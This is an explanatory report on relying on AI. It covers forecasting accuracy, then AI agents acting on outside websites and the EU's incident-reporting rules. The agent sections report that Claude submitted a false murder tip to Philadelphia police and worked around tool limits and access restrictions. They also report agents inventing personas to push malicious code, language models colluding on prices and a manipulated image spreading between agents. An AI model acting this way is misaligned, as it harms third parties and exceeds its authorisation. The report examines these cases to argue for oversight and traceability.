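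Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but less accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. They predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme those records would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to miss the same events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may come from their shared training data, ERA5, which would make it a possible source of common-cause failure for AI forecasts around the world.

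Six months later, Wessel and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair. A model trained to reduce squared error will predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 32°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. A forecast of 36°C has a squared error of 16 either way, while a forecast of 32°C or 40°C has an average squared error of 32. The model therefore learns to forecast 36°C, which misses the 50% chance of a record. A run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 40°C.

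To address this, they compared ensembles, which can represent that 50% chance. They tested two from Google DeepMind against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

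The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some hours. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, by 7% to 19%, but about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles.

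The two studies give good reason not to rely on a single AI forecast for record heat, and they suggest that an AI ensemble is a better guide than an uncorrected physics-based one. They don't settle the question for cold and wind, which only Zhang and colleagues tested, or for extreme rain, which neither study tested. Neither team worked for the models' developers, and both could examine the claims because the forecasts and observations were public. In other fields, few buyers of AI could get two independent assessments within six months.

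### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts have improved faster, at least for storm tracks. By early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's five-day track forecasts by as much as 30%, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and covered the Atlantic and much of the Pacific.

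Forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, which hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October, differed clearly between models. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. The European and American AI ensembles fell in between. One storm is weak evidence by itself, but these results agree with the season's figures.

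AI has done less well at forecasting how strong storms become. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model had essentially negative skill at this, meaning that the historical average would have been more accurate. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast. Google's model was also less accurate on the strength of Isaias than the center's official forecast, which blends several models.

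Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes. A model's predicted storm track can move from one coast to another within six hours, and a county can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations to match. The center accepts slightly less accuracy in return for steadier advice. Track scores don't measure steadiness, so a model can rank first on all of them and still be hard to use.

### Paying for the observations

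AI has greatly reduced the computing needed to produce a forecast, but weather balloons and satellites cost as much as ever. Each country pays for its own, while much of the benefit goes abroad. Suppose ten countries each run a station that costs 3 units a year and produces 10 units of benefit, of which 2 stay at home and 8 are shared among the other nine. If all ten keep their stations, each country has a net gain of 7. A country that closes its station pays nothing and still receives 8 from the others, so it is better off by 1. If every country closes its station for this reason, they all end up with 0. The same collective action problem led two rival firms to drop their fallbacks.

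Recent cuts in the United States have tested how robust the arrangement is. The National Weather Service reduced balloon launches in March 2025 because layoffs had left it short of staff (Pillion (2025), in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*). For months, much of the central and western part of the country missed the morning launch that WMO standards require. Normal launches resumed on 1 November 2026, but Alaska still had gaps, which can also affect forecasts further east (Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*).

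Gerard, who criticised the cuts, acknowledges that the evidence of harm to the models is mixed. Centres can measure how much observations improve forecasts by rerunning old forecasts without them, but they can't add data from a balloon that nobody launched. The harm from missing observations is therefore harder to show than the money saved.

A larger gap could open in the 2030s. The Trump administration cut the next series of US weather satellites from six to four and their instruments from five to two, which lowered the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. Congress's audit office found it unclear whether the new satellites would match the current ones (Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting*). AI could make such cuts more tempting, because forecasts may keep improving for years while the observations behind them get worse.

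### Private models and public data

In the tests by Wessel and colleagues, Google's forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis, which relies on government-funded observations. In turn, the US National Hurricane Center has used Google's model in its official forecasts since 2025, and NOAA built its single AI forecast by adapting a Google DeepMind model, according to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*.

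But the arrangement depends on Google's goodwill. WMO's members are states and territories, so its duty to share data doesn't oblige a company to keep publishing forecasts. If Google withdrew its hurricane model or began to charge for it, taxpayers could end up paying for a product made with their own data. The center would lose its best guide to storm tracks but would still have the European and American models, so it is much less exposed than a bank with one vendor. Public agencies could protect themselves further by giving early access to observations only to companies that submit their forecasts for public scoring.

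Forecasters can know how accurate the model is without knowing why it is right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". Google did not answer questions for that report.

### Countries that rely on foreign models

When Tropical Cyclone Maila approached Papua New Guinea in April 2026, the country's forecasters used a cloud platform, satellite images, a physics-based model and an AI model called Fengqing, all from China. This account comes from *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026), published by China Economic Net, a state outlet with an interest in presenting the help as a success. But such dependence is common. Only half of the world's countries report having adequate early warning systems for several kinds of hazard,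 according to WMO (2023), and few could afford a global model of their own.

AI lowers one barrier, because a weather service with a single suitable processor can download and run an open model such as AIFS. It would still need a starting state, called an analysis, from one of the global centres, so it would depend on a foreign analysis instead of a foreign forecast. This is some improvement because the service could choose among several centres' analyses, provided it had a model that worked with each. ECMWF has also made a set of its forecasts free to all WMO members, as its *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (2026) announced in November.

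Poorer countries may also find it harder to check what they receive. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, Africa was among the regions where the AI ensembles had the smallest advantage over the physics-based one. Where weather stations are scarce, local forecasters have less evidence of whether a model that is excellent on average performs well in their area. Their experience fills part of the gap, and WMO has warned them not to let it lapse. PINA's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026) takes its headline from that warning.

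### Keeping the physics-based models

Physics-based models supply the starting state for AI forecasts and the reconstructions of past weather that AI models learn from. They also serve as a comparison and a fallback. In its spring 2026 newsletter, ECMWF states that the aim is to combine the two kinds of model, not to replace the physics-based one (ECMWF (2026)). The success of NOAA's hybrid supports this approach, since the two kinds of model make different mistakes and are therefore more useful in combination.

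A finance ministry that sees an AI forecast match a physics-based one with 0.3% of the computing may ask why it pays for both. Each country could reason that some other centre will keep a physics-based model running. If most centres gave theirs up, the remaining forecasts would share more of their training data and perhaps more of their weaknesses. Agencies could guard against this by agreeing which centres will maintain a full physics-based system and sharing the cost.

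Forecasting has an unusual position on the three-stage scale. Its failures can cross borders, like those of planetary infrastructure, but for now a centre that lost its AI model could fall back on the physics-based one and issue a forecast the same day.

### What made the system legible

AI weather forecasting benefited most from having fast, measurable outcomes. Checking one daily forecast against 5,778 stations at two hours of the day gives about 4.2 million comparisons a year, although neighbouring stations often record similar weather. The forecast also doesn't change the weather, so it can be compared with what happens. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether the customer was honest, and a hospital that treats a patient early can't see what would have happened otherwise. Both could still follow up a random sample, but this would take longer and provide less information than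 checking a forecast.

Shared data mattered too, because it let outsiders score a model without asking its developer. Banks, hospitals and employers hold records that are confidential or commercially valuable, so outsiders usually see only the results the owner chooses to publish. Some fields could partly copy the weather archives. Hospitals, for example, could log an AI system's predictions in a common format before the outcomes are known and let an independent body hold the log.

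The common interest in sharing data is probably the hardest condition for other sectors to reproduce. Every country gets far more weather data than it gives, and rivals can share pressure readings without losing an advantage. Companies that sell general-purpose AI would often be giving information to competitors, and treaty bodies concerned with AI in general have no routine of shared measurement like the daily balloon launch. Weather services also had decades to agree on data formats and ways to score forecasts before AI arrived, while other sectors would have to agree on theirs with AI systems already in use.

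## AI agents acting across organisations

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software, already work on other organisations' websites without common records of the kind weather services agreed on long before AI. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

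Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", briefed the White House and notified each agency. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic's report mentions the White House only as having been briefed.

### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders. In the message, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude wrote that it "recall[ed] seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a suspect, and Claude left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

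Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. Its instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. This doesn't explain the tip well, because no restriction was blocking Claude. Anthropic's more specific explanation is that Claude appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the police received the message without this explanation.

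The police email system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether a similar message with a plausible name and phone number would have reached a detective.

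### Why it took 81 days

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic found it and shut down the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The two sides met | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

Most of the delay was in detection. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had started to review old test transcripts in July, but it began with cybersecurity tests and left apparently lower-risk ones until last. That order made sense because Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

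The volume of records is also a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another of the company's searches. Reading that many transcripts at one a minute, without a break, would take a person about 915 years, so software has to do the first pass. If the software wrongly flagged only one transcript in 100,000, people would still have about 4,800 false alarms to read.

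The last nine days are harder to excuse. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. Its report dates the notification to 8 October, while the police date it to 7 October. But, as Novaknown points out, the company knew enough on 28 September to shut down the test. It could have sent a short warning that day and the details later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A legal deadline for reporting might have saved up to nine days, while faster detection could have saved up to 72.

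Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The 19 might never have been submitted if someone had noticed the July tip within a few days instead of weeks and Anthropic had then blocked form submissions in all its tests. The police could have raised the alarm themselves if the tip had shown who sent it.

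### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains Claude and moving internal agents onto centrally managed systems. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's new blocking software stopped every case in the report when the company tested it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company built the software after seeing those cases and the next mistake may look different.

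Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard, software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, and blocks the action before it happens. This software would probably not have blocked Claude from filling in the public form in the Philadelphia test, because Claude was supposed to be on the internet and filling in such forms is ordinary there.

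The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. One run can include several actions, so the figures don't show what share of runs included an unauthorised action.

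Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who used to head the US government's centre for AI standards, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification. For now, the public learns about most such cases because a developer searched its own records and chose to publish what it found. Cutting off internet access also works only for tests, because customers buy agents largely to act on other people's systems. The owners of those systems need some way to deal with the agents.

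### What the other side needs to know

The five questions for a dependant are meant for someone who has chosen to rely on an AI system, or who at least receives a service through it. The Philadelphia police had done neither. An organisation in that position has more urgent questions about the agent that approaches it.

| What an outsider needs to know | What could provide the answer | What the police had |
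|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI? | A label or signature on the message | A message that read like a witness's |
| Who answers for it? | An identifier linked to a company and a contact point | Empty name and contact fields |
| What may it do? | A permission that the outsider can check | Nothing, since the instructions stayed with Anthropic |
| How can I stop or reverse it? | A way to withdraw the permission or cancel the action | Control over their own records, but not over the test |

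*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents themselves that would link actions to those responsible for them, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and remedy harm. The paper calls these systems *agent infrastructure* and compares them to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check which website it has reached and encrypts the connection. Better training of the model can't link an agent's actions to those responsible, because however well the agent behaves, the website it visits still doesn't know whose agent it is.

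### How the tools work

An *agent identifier* is a number or name attached to an agent's actions. The model's name is too broad to be useful, because millions of people may be using Claude Haiku 4.5 at once. An identifier for a single task lets the company running the agent find the exact transcript. The company can keep the user's name private and release it only when there is good reason.

Anyone can type a false identifier, so an identifier needs a *signed credential*. The sender has a private number, and everyone else can look up the matching public numbers. Software first reduces the message to a short number, its *digest*. In a toy example, the digest is 4, the private number is 7 and the public numbers are 3 and 33.

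1. The sender raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
2. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest.
3. If somebody has altered the message so that its digest is 5, the numbers no longer match and the recipient rejects it.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the private number from the public ones. A valid signature shows who holds the key and that the message hasn't changed, but not that the message is true. Claude's tip would still have been false if it had been signed, but the police would have known whom to contact.

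A *delegated permission* sets out what an agent may do on someone else's behalf. It is usually a token, a piece of data that names the service, the permitted actions and an expiry time. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second permission should allow nothing that the first does not. For example, an agent that may spend £100 by Friday can let a helper spend £40 by Thursday, but not £400.

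A permission differs from an instruction because software outside the model enforces it. Claude's instructions left the model to decide what counted as "destructive". They also listed only prohibited actions, so they allowed anything the author forgot to prohibit. A list of permitted actions would block useful work the author forgot to include, but that is the better mistake when running tests on strangers' websites.

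*Action logs* record what the agent did, when, under which permission and with what result. Each entry can include the digest of the previous one, so anyone who changes an entry has to change every entry after it. Anthropic evidently had good logs, since it could reconstruct the tip word for word ten weeks later. But the police did not know the logs existed, and nobody at Anthropic had looked at them.

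An agent's operator could publish a *contact point*, with a person on duty who can stop the agent, much as many websites already publish a small file that tells security researchers where to report flaws. Reversing an action is harder. A shop can cancel an order before it dispatches the goods, but an operator can't take back a tip once a detective has read it. For irreversible actions, the receiving site could add a pause in which either side can withdraw. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes submitted forms by mistake because it expected another confirmation page, so some sites would prevent errors by adding one.

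### Protocols and standards

The most widely used protocols cover only part of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it over in December 2025 to a body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The November 2025 version sets out how a tool can require an access token, which must have been issued for that tool, so an agent can't reuse permission for a calendar to open a payroll system. But the protocol doesn't require developers to include authorisation.

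MCP also lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Under the protocol's definitions, a tool that only adds something isn't destructive. A tool for submitting police tips would therefore be correctly labelled non-destructive, since a tip adds a record and deletes nothing. The test instructions also used the word "destructive" and seem to have left the same gap for actions that cause harm without deleting anything.

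Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that work with other agents, in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that gives its name, its provider, its skills and how to log in to it. Each job gets its own ID, and the agent that requested the job can ask to cancel it. Providers can sign their cards but don't have to. With A2A, the outsider can therefore get partial answers to all four questions, but only if both sides have adopted it.

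Neither protocol would have helped in Philadelphia, because Claude used an ordinary web form made for people. For sites like that, the agent's operator can instead sign each request, and the site looks up the operator's public key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does this, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group in 2025 to standardise the method.

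The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started later. Its AI centre asked for advice on securing agents in January 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards in February. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards, including MCP, to agents. All of these steps were preliminary, and NIST's standards are normally voluntary for companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still names developing and standardising agent protocols as a key challenge. It finds the infrastructure least mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, which is what the Philadelphia police needed it to do.

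### One purchase and four records

A hypothetical purchase shows what happens when several agents each keep good but separate records. A clinic asks its AI agent to buy 10 boxes of gloves for at most £100. The agent orders through an online marketplace, where the seller lists gloves in packs of 10 boxes at £70 a pack. The marketplace's software turns "10 boxes" into 10 packs, the seller's agent confirms the order, and the bank pays £700. The clinic receives 100 boxes.

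| Who | Its own reference | What its record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | Task 17 | An order for 10 boxes, with a limit of £100 | How the marketplace read "boxes" |
| Marketplace | Order 402 | 10 packs for the clinic's account | The clinic's limit |
| Seller's agent | Sale 96 | 10 packs at £70 each, sent on time | What the clinic asked for |
| Bank | Payment 8813 | £700 from the clinic to the marketplace | The goods, the seller and the agent's part |

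Every record is accurate, but none shows the mistake. The reference number changes at each handover, so an investigator has to match records by time and amount. If the marketplace takes 6,000 orders an hour and the parties' clocks differ by up to a minute either way, about 200 orders fall within the two-minute window. If 2% of those cost £700, four orders could be the right one. With four candidates at each of the three links between records, there are 64 possible trails.

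With a common identifier, the buyer's agent would create a transaction number, and every party would store it next to its own reference. An investigator could ask each party for its records under that number and see within minutes that the order changed from boxes to packs at the marketplace. This wouldn't settle who pays. The marketplace could argue that the clinic's agent should have read the listing, and the clinic could reply that the marketplace's software changed its order.

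The number wouldn't have prevented the mistake either. To prevent it, someone able to enforce the £100 limit would have had to know about it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign *mandates* that record what they want to buy and on what terms. If the clinic's mandate had been sent with the payment, the bank or the card network could have refused the £700. The clinic would have had no gloves that day, but that usually costs less than buying ten times too many.

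### What developers disclose

Buyers often can't find out how an agent handles any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy in the sample, only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most developers documented no default practice of telling other people that they were dealing with an AI.

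Developers may have run tests that they didn't document publicly, and some business suppliers give customers details in private. But those details don't help outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, who had no contract with Anthropic. Some products in the index have also changed since it was compiled. An agent's behaviour depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. A developer may have tested the model thoroughly and published the results without testing what happens when a customer connects it to a browser and a credit card.

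### How groups of agents fail

The gloves went wrong even though each participant did its job. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines records of failures in systems where several AI agents share a task. It identifies 14 kinds of failure and groups them into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The models studied were weaker than today's, so the failure rates are out of date, but the categories are likely to last longer because people in organisations fail in similar ways.

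When AI agents from different companies work together, no single designer can read every log and fix the handovers. If a purchase passes through four agents that each handle their step correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole purchase goes right about 92% of the time. A final check that catches four in five mistakes would cut the failure rate from about 8% to 1.6%, but somebody has to pay for it, and each company can reasonably think the mistakes start elsewhere. The check is also likely to catch fewer mistakes if the agent doing it runs on the same model as the one that made them, because copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

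*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates failures to coordinate, like the one over the gloves, from conflict and from collusion, where agents cooperate at other people's expense. Collusion is the hardest to see from one company's records. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Each firm's log would show an agent trying to earn a good profit, so only someone who could compare several firms' logs, such as the marketplace or a competition authority, would see the pattern.

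A shared bias can also reshape a market without any collusion. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. If only one customer's agent had this bias, that customer would lose a little money. If most customers' agents had it, businesses would have to compete on speed, and any that spent money on quality instead would lose sales. Newer models may be less biased in this way, and developers could correct the bias once they knew about it. However, the bias was found by simulating both sides' agents together, which a company would not do when testing only its own agent.

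Agents can also pass on harmful instructions. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents in *Agent Smith* and found that a manipulated image given to one of them could spread through their conversations to almost all the others. If the number of affected agents doubles in every round of conversations, one becomes about a million in 20 rounds. Real agents don't all talk to one another so freely, and companies can filter what agents receive. Still, to stop such a spread, the companies involved would need to trace which agents had exchanged messages, much as health workers trace an infectious patient's contacts. They couldn't do this using separate logs without common identifiers.

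### Privacy, control and agents without identifiers

An identifier that makes agents traceable can make their users traceable too. If an agent showed the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a political website, the three could combine their records and learn a lot about its user. This is especially a problem for police report forms, because people who fear reprisals need to report crimes anonymously, and some may want an AI to help them write.

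Much of this risk comes from using the same identifier everywhere. An agent can instead show each site a different identifier, which only its provider can link to the others. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that normally show no identity at all. Distinctive wording is placed in the content that the agent processes, and if something goes wrong, the vendor searches its records for that wording to find the account responsible. The researchers report near-perfect detection when nobody is trying to avoid it, and a version based on meaning rather than exact words still worked when an attacker paraphrased the text. People don't have to register their agents in advance, but somebody has to suspect an agent, as nobody did in Philadelphia, and work out which vendor to ask.

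Both methods leave the vendor with a detailed record of what its customers do, which thieves and governments may want. Limiting how long vendors keep records would help, but the Philadelphia tip was discovered only after 72 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would never have found it. An identifier can also protect privacy, because without one an investigator might have to look through 200 customers' purchases to find the clinic's order.

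Whoever issues the credentials also gains power, because they could charge high fees, refuse a competitor's agents or cut off a country. Websites have used a similar system for decades. Many organisations issue the certificates behind HTTPS, and one large issuer, Let's Encrypt, provides them for free. Public logs list the certificates, so outsiders can spot a false one. When attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011 and created false certificates, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

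That history is only partly reassuring. Competition kept certificates cheap, but a few browser makers still decide which issuers to trust. For agents, the companies that filter traffic for millions of websites might make that decision, and some of them would also like to charge agents for access. Open standards and multiple issuers would limit this power but not remove it.

A credential system can also fail, as Cloudflare's login page did in November 2025. If agents' credentials last 24 hours and expire at random times, an hour-long failure at the issuer stops only about 4% of agents. If credentials last one hour, the same failure stops every agent by the end of that hour. But where sites rely only on expiry to block agents, a 24-hour credential can let a misbehaving agent keep working for up to a day after its operator withdraws permission. One-hour credentials may therefore be justified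 for payments, while 24-hour credentials may be suitable for reading public web pages.

Some agents carry no identifier, so a missing label doesn't show that a message came from a person. Criminals won't label their agents, and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer with no vendor to keep a log. The agent that invented personas in the UK tests suggests that even an agent from a well-known company might hide what it is.

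Labels would still help with mistakes by companies that want to behave well, which seem to account for most of Anthropic's cases. They would also let a site treat unlabelled messages with more care. Suppose a police form receives 100 messages a day, 80 from people and 20 from agents, and 15 of the agents carry labels. Staff can set those 15 aside, but they have to find the other five among the remaining 85 messages. If the department makes everyone prove they are human, some witnesses will stay silent, and losing one real tip could do more harm than receiving all five false ones. The department would probably do better to let people stay anonymous and keep checking tips before acting on them.

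## International reporting and oversight of AI

The Philadelphia police learned who had sent their false tip because Anthropic chose to tell them. When AI may have injured someone, several laws require a report by a deadline. But these laws are national or European, while one model can serve hospitals on several continents. A hypothetical incident suggests how much they would reveal.

### One wrong dose in three countries

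Suppose a US company uses its own general-purpose AI model to build an assistant that checks drug doses, and sells it to hospitals. The assistant runs in a data centre in Ireland, and doctors in France, Britain and Zambia use it. After an update, it recommends too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys. In one month 15 of these patients bleed badly, five in each country and each in a different hospital. One of the French patients dies.

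European and British regulators usually class software that recommends treatment for a particular patient as a medical device. If they class the assistant as one, the main duties in December 2026 are as follows.

| Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| French hospitals | France's medical device regulator | Without delay |
| The company, on the French and British patients | Each country's medical device regulator | 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 15 days for other serious incidents |
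| The company, on its model's part in the harm | The EU's AI Office | 10 days for a death and 15 for serious injury, if it has signed the EU's code of practice |
| The company, on patients in all three countries | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it sells the same device in the US | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent serious harm |
| The data centre in Ireland | Nobody, because its computers worked | No deadline |

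Nobody has to tell Zambia under these rules. Its regulator would depend on local hospitals or on a warning from the company.

France and Britain also have a two-day deadline for serious threats to public health. A faulty update that reaches every hospital probably qualifies, but only after somebody has noticed that the cases are connected, which is difficult from inside one country. If each country normally has two such bleeds a month and cases occur independently, a country would see five or more in a month by chance about once every 19 months, so an official might reasonably wait for the next month's figures. Across the three countries, where six a month is normal, 15 or more would happen by chance only about once in 60 years.

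The company is in the best position to add up the cases, but it has the most to lose from doing so. The FDA might receive reports of all 15 cases, but US law doesn't treat all medical software as a device. If doctors can check the reasons for the assistant's advice themselves, the FDA may receive no reports. The AI Office would learn of the cases the company had linked to its model, though it is unclear whether the company would have to include patients outside the EU.

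All of these deadlines depend on someone suspecting the AI. A doctor whose patient bleeds on a blood thinner will probably suspect the drug, and might report a side effect to the medicines regulator. More than 150 countries, including Zambia, pool such reports in a World Health Organization database that analysts in Uppsala, Sweden, search for patterns. The programme began in 1968, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in many countries. The analysts might well notice the extra bleeds but blame the drug. Adding a question to the form about whether software had recommended the dose could help them find the right cause with little extra effort.

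### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses including safety components of critical infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring. The infrastructure category covers AI that helps keep road traffic, digital networks and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity safe. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible.

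In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the law in October 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
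|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, which could take years. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

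The amendments did not postpone the article on serious incidents, which took effect on 2 August 2026. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so on a plain reading no provider has to report incidents under it yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the procedure providers will have to follow once those rules apply.

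1. An organisation that uses the system and identifies a serious incident tells the provider immediately. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours.
2. The provider reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. It has 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first.
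3. The provider investigates, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately.

In the invented case, the company would want to reverse its faulty update within the hour. It could protect both the patients and the evidence by saving a copy of the faulty version before reversing it.

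Even in 2028, the dosing assistant would mostly fall outside this procedure. For medical devices, the AI Act requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, while injuries are reported to medical device regulators. Taylor Wessing explains that the draft guidance applies the same approach to other sectors with equivalent reporting duties, including finance under DORA and critical infrastructure under EU security rules. This spares companies from reporting the same event twice. But if one model misled a hospital, a bank and a water company in the same week, three regulators would receive reports under three laws, and the authorities responsible for AI might receive none.

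The amendments do bring some reports together. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the company will report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep data, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. This arrangement excludes medical devices and critical infrastructure, two of the fields where a shared fault could do the most harm.

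The amendment would cover emergency triage software that isn't a medical device. If such software failed in France and its US maker had its legal representative in Ireland, the AI Office would have to pass the report to the Irish authority. The amendment neither requires the office to tell the French authority as well nor prevents it from doing so.

The Act's public database will be of limited help to hospitals or their patients. Providers must register the high-risk uses that the law lists, but medical devices are not on that list, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but since the amendments the entry no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons or name the countries where the system is on sale. The public can't request the full assessment, although national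 authorities can.

The rules on general-purpose models fill part of the gap. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines, which are listed in the table of duties. Most of the largest Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. The duties apply in every sector where a model is used, so the AI Office could connect the incidents at the hospital, the bank and the water company if the developer knew about all three. A developer often won't know, because its customers build their own products on the model and see the results first.

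### The OECD's common form

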